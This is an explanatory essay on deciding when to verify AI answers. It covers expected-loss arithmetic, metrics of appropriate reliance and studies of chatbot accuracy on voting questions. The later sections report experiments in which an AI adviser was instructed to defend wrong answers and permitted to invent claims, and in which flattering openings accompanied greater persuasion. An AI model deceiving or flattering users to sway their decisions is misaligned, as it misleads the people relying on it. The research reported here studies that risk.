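
### Doing the task oneself

The freelancer could also work through the tax rules without the chatbot. Suppose this takes an evening that she values at £60, and she gets such questions right 90% of the time. She can then expect to lose £60 + 0.1 × £2,000 = £260, far more than if she used the chatbot and checked its answer.

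Her own ability matters even if she uses the chatbot, because when she catches an error she still needs an answer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this in a model of workers who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the person is right with probability q and doing the task costs them w, checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × (q × L − w) > c

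With the freelancer's numbers and a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, this raises the break-even loss from £125 to about £206. The table shows what she should do about her £2,000 question for chatbots of different accuracy, assuming a check catches 80% of errors whichever chatbot she uses.

| Cost of checking | Do it herself if the chatbot's accuracy is | Check its answer if its accuracy is | Accept unchecked if its accuracy is |
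|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | below 58% | 58% to 99.6% | above 99.6% |
| £50 | below 65% | 65% to 96% | above 96% |
| £200 | below 87% | never | above 87% |

When checking is easy, she can make good use of a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time. When checking is too much work, she has to choose between accepting the answer and doing the work herself. Accepting is better if p > q − w/L, where p is the chatbot's chance of being right, q is hers, w is the value of the time she saves, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Her threshold is 0.90 − 60/2,000, or 87%, which is slightly below her own accuracy because the chatbot saves her an evening. If only £300 were at stake, 70% would be enough. As the possible loss grows, the saved evening matters less, and the chatbot has to be nearly as accurate as she is.

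An experienced tax adviser might get 99.9% of these questions right for the same £60 worth of time. If she uses the 95%-accurate chatbot and a £5 check, about 1% of the final answers will still be wrong. That is good enough unless a wrong answer would cost more than about £5,800, in which case she should do the work herself. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who trust a system highly may still do a task themselves when the risks seem high.

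### What checking costs and how much it catches

The 80% figure for errors caught is an assumption, and real checks can catch far fewer. Huang and colleagues estimated the share for one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. When the clinician worked alone, their findings fully matched an expert panel's in 17 cases, and the AI's findings did in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician matched the panel in 15 cases and spent about a third less time. In their model, this means the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate is very rough because it depends on a single X-ray, the difference between 14 and 15. But if a check caught only 9%, the freelancer's break-even loss under the simple rule would be about £1,100 instead of £125.

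Making a check quicker can make it less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group checked against the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI-written explanation of the answer. People who saw the paragraphs were faster than those who had the full article, and about as accurate. People who read the explanations were also fast, but they caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so the result may not hold when the AI is told to look for faults.

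Under the rule, such a shortcut can increase the expected loss. If an explanation cut the freelancer's checking cost from £5 to £2 but let her catch only half of the errors, her expected loss would rise from £25 to £52.

People do adjust how much they rely on AI, at least roughly, to the effort of checking it and the benefit of being right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. On hard mazes they helped, because following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that people relied less on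 AI advice when money was at stake.

Outside the laboratory, most people say they check some answers and not others. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most verify answers at least some of the time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of the selective checkers said they consider how much harm a wrong answer would do, as the rule recommends. Others check only when an answer looks odd, which catches absurd errors but can miss plausible ones, such as a tax deadline that is wrong by two weeks.

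### Trustworthy for whom?

The novice and the expert in the tax example need different things from the same chatbot. Schlicker and colleagues account for this by defining actual trustworthiness relative to one person's standards for one task at one time. The same accuracy on the same data can therefore be high enough for one user and too low for another.

In one example from medical diagnosis, a novice and an expert each want a system that will do better than they would on their own. The novice might find 85% accuracy enough, while the expert might need 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time is then trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert. If the novice's own skill improves, they will need a more accurate system, so the same system can become less trustworthy for them without changing.

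People with the same standard can also get different performance from the same system. In another of their examples, two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want a system that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. It reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first person. A published average could hide this difference. If nine in ten test images showed light skin, the average accuracy would be 93.5%, and both people would think the system met their standard.

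Schlicker and colleagues accept that a person can make a system more trustworthy by lowering their standards, and think this is useful for people who expect near-perfection. Without a limit, this would make every system trustworthy for someone careless enough. The size of the possible loss sets that limit, because the freelancer's penalty would be £2,000 whether or not she worried about it. People can reasonably set different standards depending on their aims and alternatives, but they can also be mistaken about what is at stake.

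### Voting information in 2026

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested how well ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features answered questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that in October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline.

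Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, said it had improved the product's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through a developer interface instead of the website. The researchers replied that they had compared the two and got similar results. That weakens Anthropic's objection, although the researchers made the comparison themselves and did not publish it.

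A second test found similar gaps between products. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put questions about ten states to six models in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the questions in English, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, and the other four to between 61% and 66%. Across all six models, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out details a voter would need. For questions in English, the share ranged from 52% in Ohio to 82% in Pennsylvania. These figures are approximate, since the researchers asked each question only once and used developer interfaces for five of the six models. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the models would probably do better in the country as a whole.

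Several models made some of the same errors. Arizona has temporarily changed the time voters get to fix a mismatched signature on their ballot from five business days to five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. A voter who checked one chatbot against another could easily have gotten the same wrong answer from both, so checking this way may catch few errors.

An official website is a much better check, and under the rule it is worth using even when little is at stake. Suppose checking takes a minute, worth 50 cents, and catches 95% of misleading answers. At the 5.9% rate NPR reported, checking is worthwhile for anyone who would pay at least $9 to avoid losing their vote. If chatbots misled voters a tenth as often, it would still be worthwhile for anyone who would pay at least about $90. Chatbots could make checking easier by directing voters to the right page,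 but ChatGPT and Google AI directed them to their state's election website less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%*.

### When someone else bears the loss

At work, the person who decides whether to check an AI's answer often bears little of the loss if it is wrong. Suppose an error in a report would cost an employee the equivalent of £50 in embarrassment and cost her company £5,000. The AI is right 95% of the time, and a check that costs her £5 catches 80% of its errors. Checking would be worthwhile for her only if an error cost her more than £125. By not checking, she saves £3 on average, but the company loses an extra £200 on average. She may already understand the AI's accuracy perfectly, in which case teaching her about its errors would not help.

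Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and their model shows that a better AI can make it worse. In their main example, a worker does a task correctly 75% of the time, and success instead of failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose that this worker can't spot the AI's errors and that doing the task takes effort worth 3 points. If the AI is right 50% of the time, the worker would lose an average of 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 points by handing over the task, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, the average loss falls to 1.4 points, and the worker hands over the task. The employer then gets correct work 65% of the time instead of 75%.

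Employers can give workers a larger stake in the result or, if they can observe checking, reward it directly. In the model, rewarding checking leads more workers to check and leaves fewer cases where the AI lowers the quality of the work. A uniform bonus for good results affects workers differently because some are better at spotting errors. Neither remedy accounts for losses to clients or patients unless the employer does. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* risked a sanction when they filed invented cases, but their client could have lost his lawsuit and had no say in whether anyone looked the cases up.

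## Why can judging a system better improve results when the system stays the same?

Two people can ask the same chatbot the same questions, get the same answers and still end up with different results, because each decides which answers to act on. For each question, a person chooses between the system's answer and an alternative, usually her own view. The accuracy of her final decisions therefore depends on her choices as well as on the system. If she gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, more of her decisions will be right, even though the system hasn't changed.

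Judging a system can improve results even when the system stays the same, but the gain is often small. A person who vets a good system's answers can easily do worse than someone who accepts them all.

### Two rates and 100 claims

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a way to measure how well people choose between their own answer and an AI's. People answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The measure ignores questions where a person's first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself. For the other questions it gives two rates, each from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

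Suppose a trainee fact-checker marks 100 claims as true or false, and sees an AI's verdict on each claim after reaching her own.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Trainee wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

Alone, the trainee gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 40 claims. On the 10 that both get wrong they give the same verdict, since there are only two to choose from, and nothing alerts her to the mistake. If she keeps her verdict whenever the AI agrees with it, the number she gets right in the end is

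50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

| How she handles the 40 disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Claims right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows it 75% of the time, at random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Usually sees which of them is right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 83 |
| Always sees which of them is right | 1 | 1 | 90 |

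The AI is the same in every row. Someone who always follows it needs no judgement and gets 80, so that is the score to beat. The trainee gains on the AI when she resists its wrong verdicts, and loses when she rejects its right ones. She comes out ahead if

10 × relative self-reliance > 30 × (1 − relative AI reliance)

At a relative AI reliance of 0.9, she rejects 3 correct AI verdicts. To beat the AI, she must then keep her own answer on more than 3 of the 10 claims that only she got right, which is a relative self-reliance above 0.3. If she follows correct advice less than two-thirds of the time, she cannot beat the AI even if she resists all of its mistakes.

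The extra 3 claims also have to be worth the time she must spend working out her own verdict on all 100.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together. A person who can't tell when the AI is right will follow its wrong advice as often as its right advice, so her two rates will add up to 1 however much she trusts it in general. A sum above 1 shows some discrimination. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The group that got the AI's verdicts without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They mostly stuck with their first answer, following right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time. That is almost no discrimination, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This isn't surprising, since people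 were right only about 55% of the time on their own, and someone who can barely do a task has little basis for judging advice about it.

### More trust is not better judgement

Suppose the trainee has no idea when the AI is right, and follows it in some share *a* of the disagreements, picked at random. She will get 60 + 20*a* claims right on average. If her editor tells her how good the AI is and she goes from following it half the time to three-quarters of the time, her score rises from 70 to 75, even though she is no better at spotting its mistakes. The most she can score this way is 80, by following it every time. A warning that made her equally suspicious of every verdict would lower her score.

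Accuracy alone therefore can't show that someone's judgement has improved. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) works out what final accuracy is possible at each rate of following an AI on two-option questions. If an AI is right on 7 questions out of 10 and a person follows it on 7, she may get 4, 6, 8 or all 10 right, depending on which 7 they are. The rate does limit accuracy, though. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who gives its answer on fewer than 60% of the questions will do worse than the AI alone.

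They also point out that two interventions can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI more often and the other by making them follow it less. If the trainee, when she disagrees with the AI, accepts its right verdicts at a rate of 0.7 and resists its wrong ones at a rate of 0.5, she judges 76 claims correctly. One course raises the first rate to 0.8, and another raises the second to 0.8. Either course brings her to 79 correct claims, but she follows the AI in 29 of the 40 disagreements after the first course and in 23 after the second. If the newspaper then bought a much better AI, the first course would serve her better because it left her more likely to follow the AI.

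The general level of trust still matters. The trainee gains 20 claims by going from never following the AI to always following it, and perfect judgement would add only 10 more. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss from too little trust after pooling ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. Only the AI was right in about 21% of cases, and only the person was right in about 13%. People switched to right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Putting these averages into the formula gives 56 + 21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80, or about 73.5%. That is better than the 69% or so that people managed alone, but worse than the 77% they would have got by always following the AI. People did discriminate a little, following 34% of right advice and 20%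 of wrong advice. The main problem was that they kept their own answer in about 70% of disagreements, even though the AI was right in about 60% of them.

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, to treat separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. Which of the two limits people's accuracy depends on the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have done much better by accepting more advice. In classing book reviews as positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Accepting more or less advice would have made little difference in that task, and only being much better at telling right advice from wrong would have brought a large gain.

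### The most that judgement can add

However well the trainee chooses between her verdict and the AI's, she can improve on the AI's score by at most 10 claims, the ones that only she got right. That number depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate each of them is. If she still gets 60 right and the AI 80, the best possible combined score is 80 when the AI is right on every claim she gets right, and 100 when they never make the same mistake. A colleague who knows less than she does but knows different things could therefore be a more useful check on the AI.

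Overlapping evidence can also mislead people about how much support a verdict has. If the trainee believes a claim because of a press release, and the AI has read the same press release, its agreement isn't independent support. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who counts shared evidence twice. She can end up less accurate with the AI than without it, and a more capable AI can make the problem worse. In a simulation, a decision rule that calibrated trust in the AI gained about 2.6 percentage points when the AI was strong and almost nothing when it was weak. The rule didn't change the AI, so this is a small, simulated example of better judgment improving results.

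Even perfect choices between human and AI answers can leave limited room for improvement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, questions on general knowledge, long documents, hard science and the detection of deception. On the questions used for the comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority of the people who answered each question were right 49.9% of the time. The people were right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices would have reached about 78%. Having a computer choose between the two answers based on how confident each side was produced 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little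 help in finding its mistakes.

A person may be unable to reach the ceiling even in principle. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If an AI's errors follow no pattern that people can detect, the best a person can do is always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and never follow it if it isn't. Judging individual answers improves results only when something about a question indicates that the AI is likely to be wrong. For example, the trainee might notice that the AI tends to fail on claims that quote a figure without a date, and distrust only those.

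Experiments broadly fit this arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both, by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about as much. In that case the AI is right in most disagreements, so a person who overrules it needs to be right about the exceptions. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and most of the systems were weaker than today's.

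### When the system is almost always right

Now suppose the newspaper replaces its AI with one that gets 98 of the 100 claims right. The trainee is no better or worse than before.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee right at first | 59 | 1 |
| Trainee wrong at first | 39 | 1 |

Her final score is now 59 + 39 × relative AI reliance + 1 × relative self-reliance. With the rates of 0.9 and 0.6 that gave her 3 more correct claims than the old AI, she gets 94.7, which is 3.3 fewer than the new AI gets alone. Perfect judgement would give 99, so her vetting could add at most one claim to the new AI's 98.

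She gains only if she rejects fewer than 1 in 39 of the right verdicts she at first disagreed with, assuming she always catches the one mistake she could catch. If she catches it only 60% of the time, she has to reject fewer than 1 in 65. Few people are that restrained when a machine contradicts them, and they have little reason to be confident on these questions, since their first answer was wrong on nearly all of them.

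An AI this accurate on a whole class of questions already exists. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of short factual questions from the combining experiment because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right, which left too little room for improvement. The majority answer among people was right on 81.7% of them.

Good judgement about such a system is still useful, but for deciding which kinds of task to give it rather than which single answers to accept. Suppose the trainee also has 100 claims about last night's council meeting, which she attended. The AI gets 50 of these right, and she gets 70. If she follows the AI on all 200 claims, 148 of her verdicts will be right. If she follows it on the first hundred and judges the council claims herself, 168 will be. For this she only needs to know that the AI can't have any information about the meeting, which is much easier than spotting its individual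 mistakes. Her trust then has what Lee and See call specificity.

Judging which tasks an AI can do well can make a large difference to results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants using AI completed about 12% more tasks, about 25% faster, when the AI could do the work. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without AI. The models of 2026 can do far more, but their accuracy is still uneven. Someone who knew that chatbots did much better on Pennsylvania's voting rules than on Ohio's could have used them for Pennsylvania and not for Ohio.

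### Wrong rate or wrong answers?

A person who falls short of the best achievable performance may be following the AI too often or too rarely, or following it at a sensible rate but on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate the losses from these two kinds of error.

They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The benchmark is the score of an imaginary ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice it allows. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is higher. The new step is to calculate the ideal decision-maker's score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The gap between the benchmark and this constrained score is the reliance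 loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. The gap between the constrained score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

With the first AI, the baseline is 80. If the information the trainee has is enough to reveal every mistake, the benchmark is 90, and the losses are as follows.

| How she handles the 40 disagreements | Share followed | Best score at that rate | Her score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
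|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Follows half, at random | 50% | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Follows 75%, at random | 75% | 90 | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| Usually sees which is right | 77.5% | 89 | 83 | 1 | 6 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

The AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so 75% is the right share to follow. The trainee who follows 75% at random has no reliance loss. Her whole shortfall of 15 comes from poor discrimination, so telling her to trust the AI more or less wouldn't address it. Always following the AI produces no discrimination loss, because someone who accepts everything never has to choose which answers to accept. A low figure in the last column therefore doesn't by itself show good judgement. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 10, to compare experiments with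 different room for improvement.

Guo and colleagues used the method to re-examine three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from an American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They advised that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

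That advice depends on how much of the discrimination loss people could have avoided. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues effectively gave the ideal decision-maker hindsight about each question. This makes the benchmark as high as possible and counts undetectable mistakes against the person. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is less certain. The method also does not identify why someone discriminates badly. The trainee may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right about a claim, or how likely she is to be right herself, and each problem needs a different remedy.

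### What experiments actually measure

Many experiments use measures that can't show whether people judge an AI's advice well. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often treat any adoption of AI advice as appropriate reliance. Their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer. Even among the 22 that remained, 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. The trainee who follows the AI in a random 75% of disagreements agrees with it on 90 claims out of 100. The one who usually sees who is right agrees with it on 91. Measuring agreement would barely distinguish them, although the first gets 75 claims right and the second 83.

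Counting mistakes can mislead too. Ten of the 22 studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts over-reliance and under-reliance across all the questions. By that count, the trainee who follows 75% at random over-relies on 17.5 claims on average, including the 10 that she and the AI both got wrong, and under-relies on 7.5. She would do better by following the AI every time, even though the count suggests that she trusts it too much. Guo and colleagues note this contradiction in published work. People do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, but most of their errors come from accepting its mistakes.

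Another ten studies use Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, which avoid the problem by excluding claims that both the person and the AI got wrong from the start. The remaining two take what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view and assess whether the AI's influence left people better or worse off.

One drawback of the two rates is that people must answer before they see the advice, as they do in 20 of the 22 studies. They may then cling to their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues think may explain why people so rarely switched to correct advice. Answering first may also make people less likely to accept bad advice, so the measurement can change the behaviour it measures. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered first followed the AI at a more suitable rate but were slightly worse at choosing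 when to follow it. Outside the laboratory, many people have no first answer, like the man with the sore knee, who asked about ibuprofen because he didn't know.

Good systems are also harder to study than bad ones. With the AI that gets 98 claims right, only 1 claim in 100 can be used to measure relative self-reliance, so an experimenter who wanted 30 such claims would need about 3,000. Researchers avoid this problem by using a weak AI or choosing questions that it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews they showed people so that it was right on only half of them. But Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people follow reliable systems too readily and unreliable ones too little, so rates measured with an AI that is wrong half the time may not hold for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

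Nearly all of these measures also need a fixed right answer, which many real decisions lack. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Novices get few questions right that the AI gets wrong, so experiments on them probably understate what an expert's judgement could add. A trainee who judges 100 claims in an afternoon also has little chance to learn where the AI goes wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure a single encounter, whereas an experienced fact-checker might have used the same system every day for a year.

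## How do people judge an AI system, and why do they misjudge it?

To choose well between her own verdicts and the AI's, the trainee fact-checker needs to know how often the AI is right and on which claims. She can't observe either directly, so like anyone who uses an AI system, she has to infer its trustworthiness from cues.

Schlicker and colleagues describe how people judge an AI system's trustworthiness and where those judgments can go wrong, drawing on psychological research into how people judge each other. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in bright clothes may conclude that the stranger is extraverted. Extraversion can't be seen directly, so the conclusion depends on the evidence and on how well the observer interprets it. People similarly judge an AI system by evidence such as its accuracy figures, speed, explanations, maker's logo or past crashes. Some of the evidence comes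 from other people, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certification label.

People judge an AI system's trustworthiness accurately only when relevant cues are available and they notice those cues and weigh them correctly.

A cue is relevant if it varies with how good the system is. A human-like manner often raises trust, but it isn't evidence of quality, because designers can give it to good and bad systems alike.

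Relevant cues may not be available. The accountant, for example, had no way of learning that his tool's maker had trained it on the test invoices.

People can't use a cue they don't notice, even if it is available. For example, a company might describe the weaknesses of its training data on a page that users can reach only through a faint link, which someone in a hurry may never see.

Finally, a person can notice a good cue and give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system influence lay people more than the results of large-scale tests do, and that people weigh an error more heavily if it comes early in their use of the system.

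The model is theoretical and doesn't predict how often each failure occurs, but it is useful because the failures need different remedies. For example, publishing more test results won't help someone who has seen the results and ignores them.

### Do people notice when an AI keeps getting things wrong?

A system's past record is one of the most relevant cues for judging it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether this record affects how far people rely on an AI.

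Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They did no better than guessing in the first two experiments. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up.

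On the first four questions, the adviser defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, it always defended the answer that the participant had rejected. The table shows how many participants switched to that answer.

| Experiment | Last question | Told the right answer after each question? | Adviser right on all of the first four | Right on half | Right on none |
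|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
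| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The third experiment gives the best comparison, because the researchers decided at random who would learn the right answers. Among people who learned them, 67% followed an adviser that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Among people who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. But there was no sign that four wrong answers in a row had made anyone more cautious. (Another 217 students in this experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.)

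Feedback helped, but not enough. In the first experiment, 61% of people switched from their own answer to that of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. They had noticed its record, since they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 and said it was often wrong. When a question has two options, an adviser that is nearly always wrong is useful, because one can choose the other answer. These participants had already chosen the other answer, but the adviser persuaded them to change it. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues, they had a relevant cue and noticed it, but gave it too little weight. In the second experiment, participants never had access to the adviser's record.

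People also relied heavily on the AI adviser from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with it on their first question switched to its answer, before it had any track record. Reliance fell only when people learned that the adviser had been wrong.

The fourth experiment also compared the AI, now OpenAI's GPT-5, with human advisers. Of 386 adults recruited online, 263 made decisions and the rest acted as advisers. Across all five questions, including those where the decision-maker and adviser already agreed, people's final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record made the AI much more persuasive but had little effect on how persuasive human advisers were.

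The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the researchers had told them, like the AI, which answer to defend. Even when defending a right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. People may therefore have had good reason to listen to the AI more.

### Why this matters for justified reliance

Anthropic's conditions and the stricter notion of warranted trust both require a person's trust to be sensitive to how reliable the system is. Jones and colleagues came close to testing this by varying how good the adviser was, but they measured reliance, not trust. Without feedback, people followed good and bad advisers about equally, so even those who followed a good one were like the student who would have believed any chatbot.

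Most people who ask a chatbot something don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether the response was right. Feedback on a financial decision may take years, and even then it may be unclear whether the advice caused the outcome. If reliance is justified only when each user's own trust is sensitive to whether the system is trustworthy, much everyday reliance on chatbots is unjustified. Defenders of this requirement can accept that conclusion, or they can allow other people to notice on the user's behalf when a system is untrustworthy.

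They can also question how far the experiments apply. The participants may have had good reason to trust the adviser at first, since chatbots often do well on questions like these, and GPT-4.5 could have answered them correctly if the researchers hadn't told it to defend wrong answers. A system that is suddenly wrong every time is also unlike one that gradually gets worse. The sessions were short, while someone who has used a chatbot for a year has had many more chances to notice its mistakes. Most participants were students, and nobody earned more for correct answers.

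People were somewhat sensitive to whether the AI was right. When they were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive defending the truth than defending a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the gap was about one point. But resisting a false claim didn't make them more suspicious of the AI on later questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

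Earlier experiments found that people could judge a human adviser's quality without feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, so some errors could be obvious, such as dating the American constitution to 1450. A wrong choice between two options is harder to recognize, especially when it comes with a good argument.

### Cues that mislead

A fluent argument is persuasive even when its conclusion is false. In the third experiment, some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a message stating which answer was correct. On the last question, where the AI always defended a wrong answer, 42% of the students who had a conversation switched to that answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

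An AI's arguments still give people some information about whether its advice is right. Jones and colleagues also looked at the first four questions in the groups without feedback, counting only cases where the person had disagreed with the AI. In conversation, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With a bare message, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation therefore gave people some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but it also made them accept more wrong advice. People who already know something about the question are best placed to benefit from the arguments.

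The AI was also more likely to persuade someone if its opening message flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for what the person had just written. They didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it made the AI more persuasive.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that an AI assistant's friendliness and its tailoring of explanations to the user had different effects. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants said whether they approved and how confident they were in the experts. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with all four groups, but it added greetings, praise and emojis for one group, related its explanations to each person's job, studies or hobbies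 for another, and did both for a third.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the added material diluted the arguments, but they didn't test either explanation. Neither feature detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant or what they decided.

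The larger effect was common to all four versions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it then approved it. The scenario had no right answer and nothing was at stake, so this shows how much the assistant influenced people, but not that they misjudged it. A few emojis are a weak test of warmth, since people already found the neutral assistant fairly warm. Months of friendly conversation might have a different effect. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant's competence lower but were more likely to follow it, so general scepticism about AI may do little to protect people from its influence.

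Detail can also make people trust a system more without giving them a reason to. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed people a model that supposedly predicted whether law graduates would pass the US bar exam. The model simply predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, but participants didn't know this. They saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and made their own predictions.
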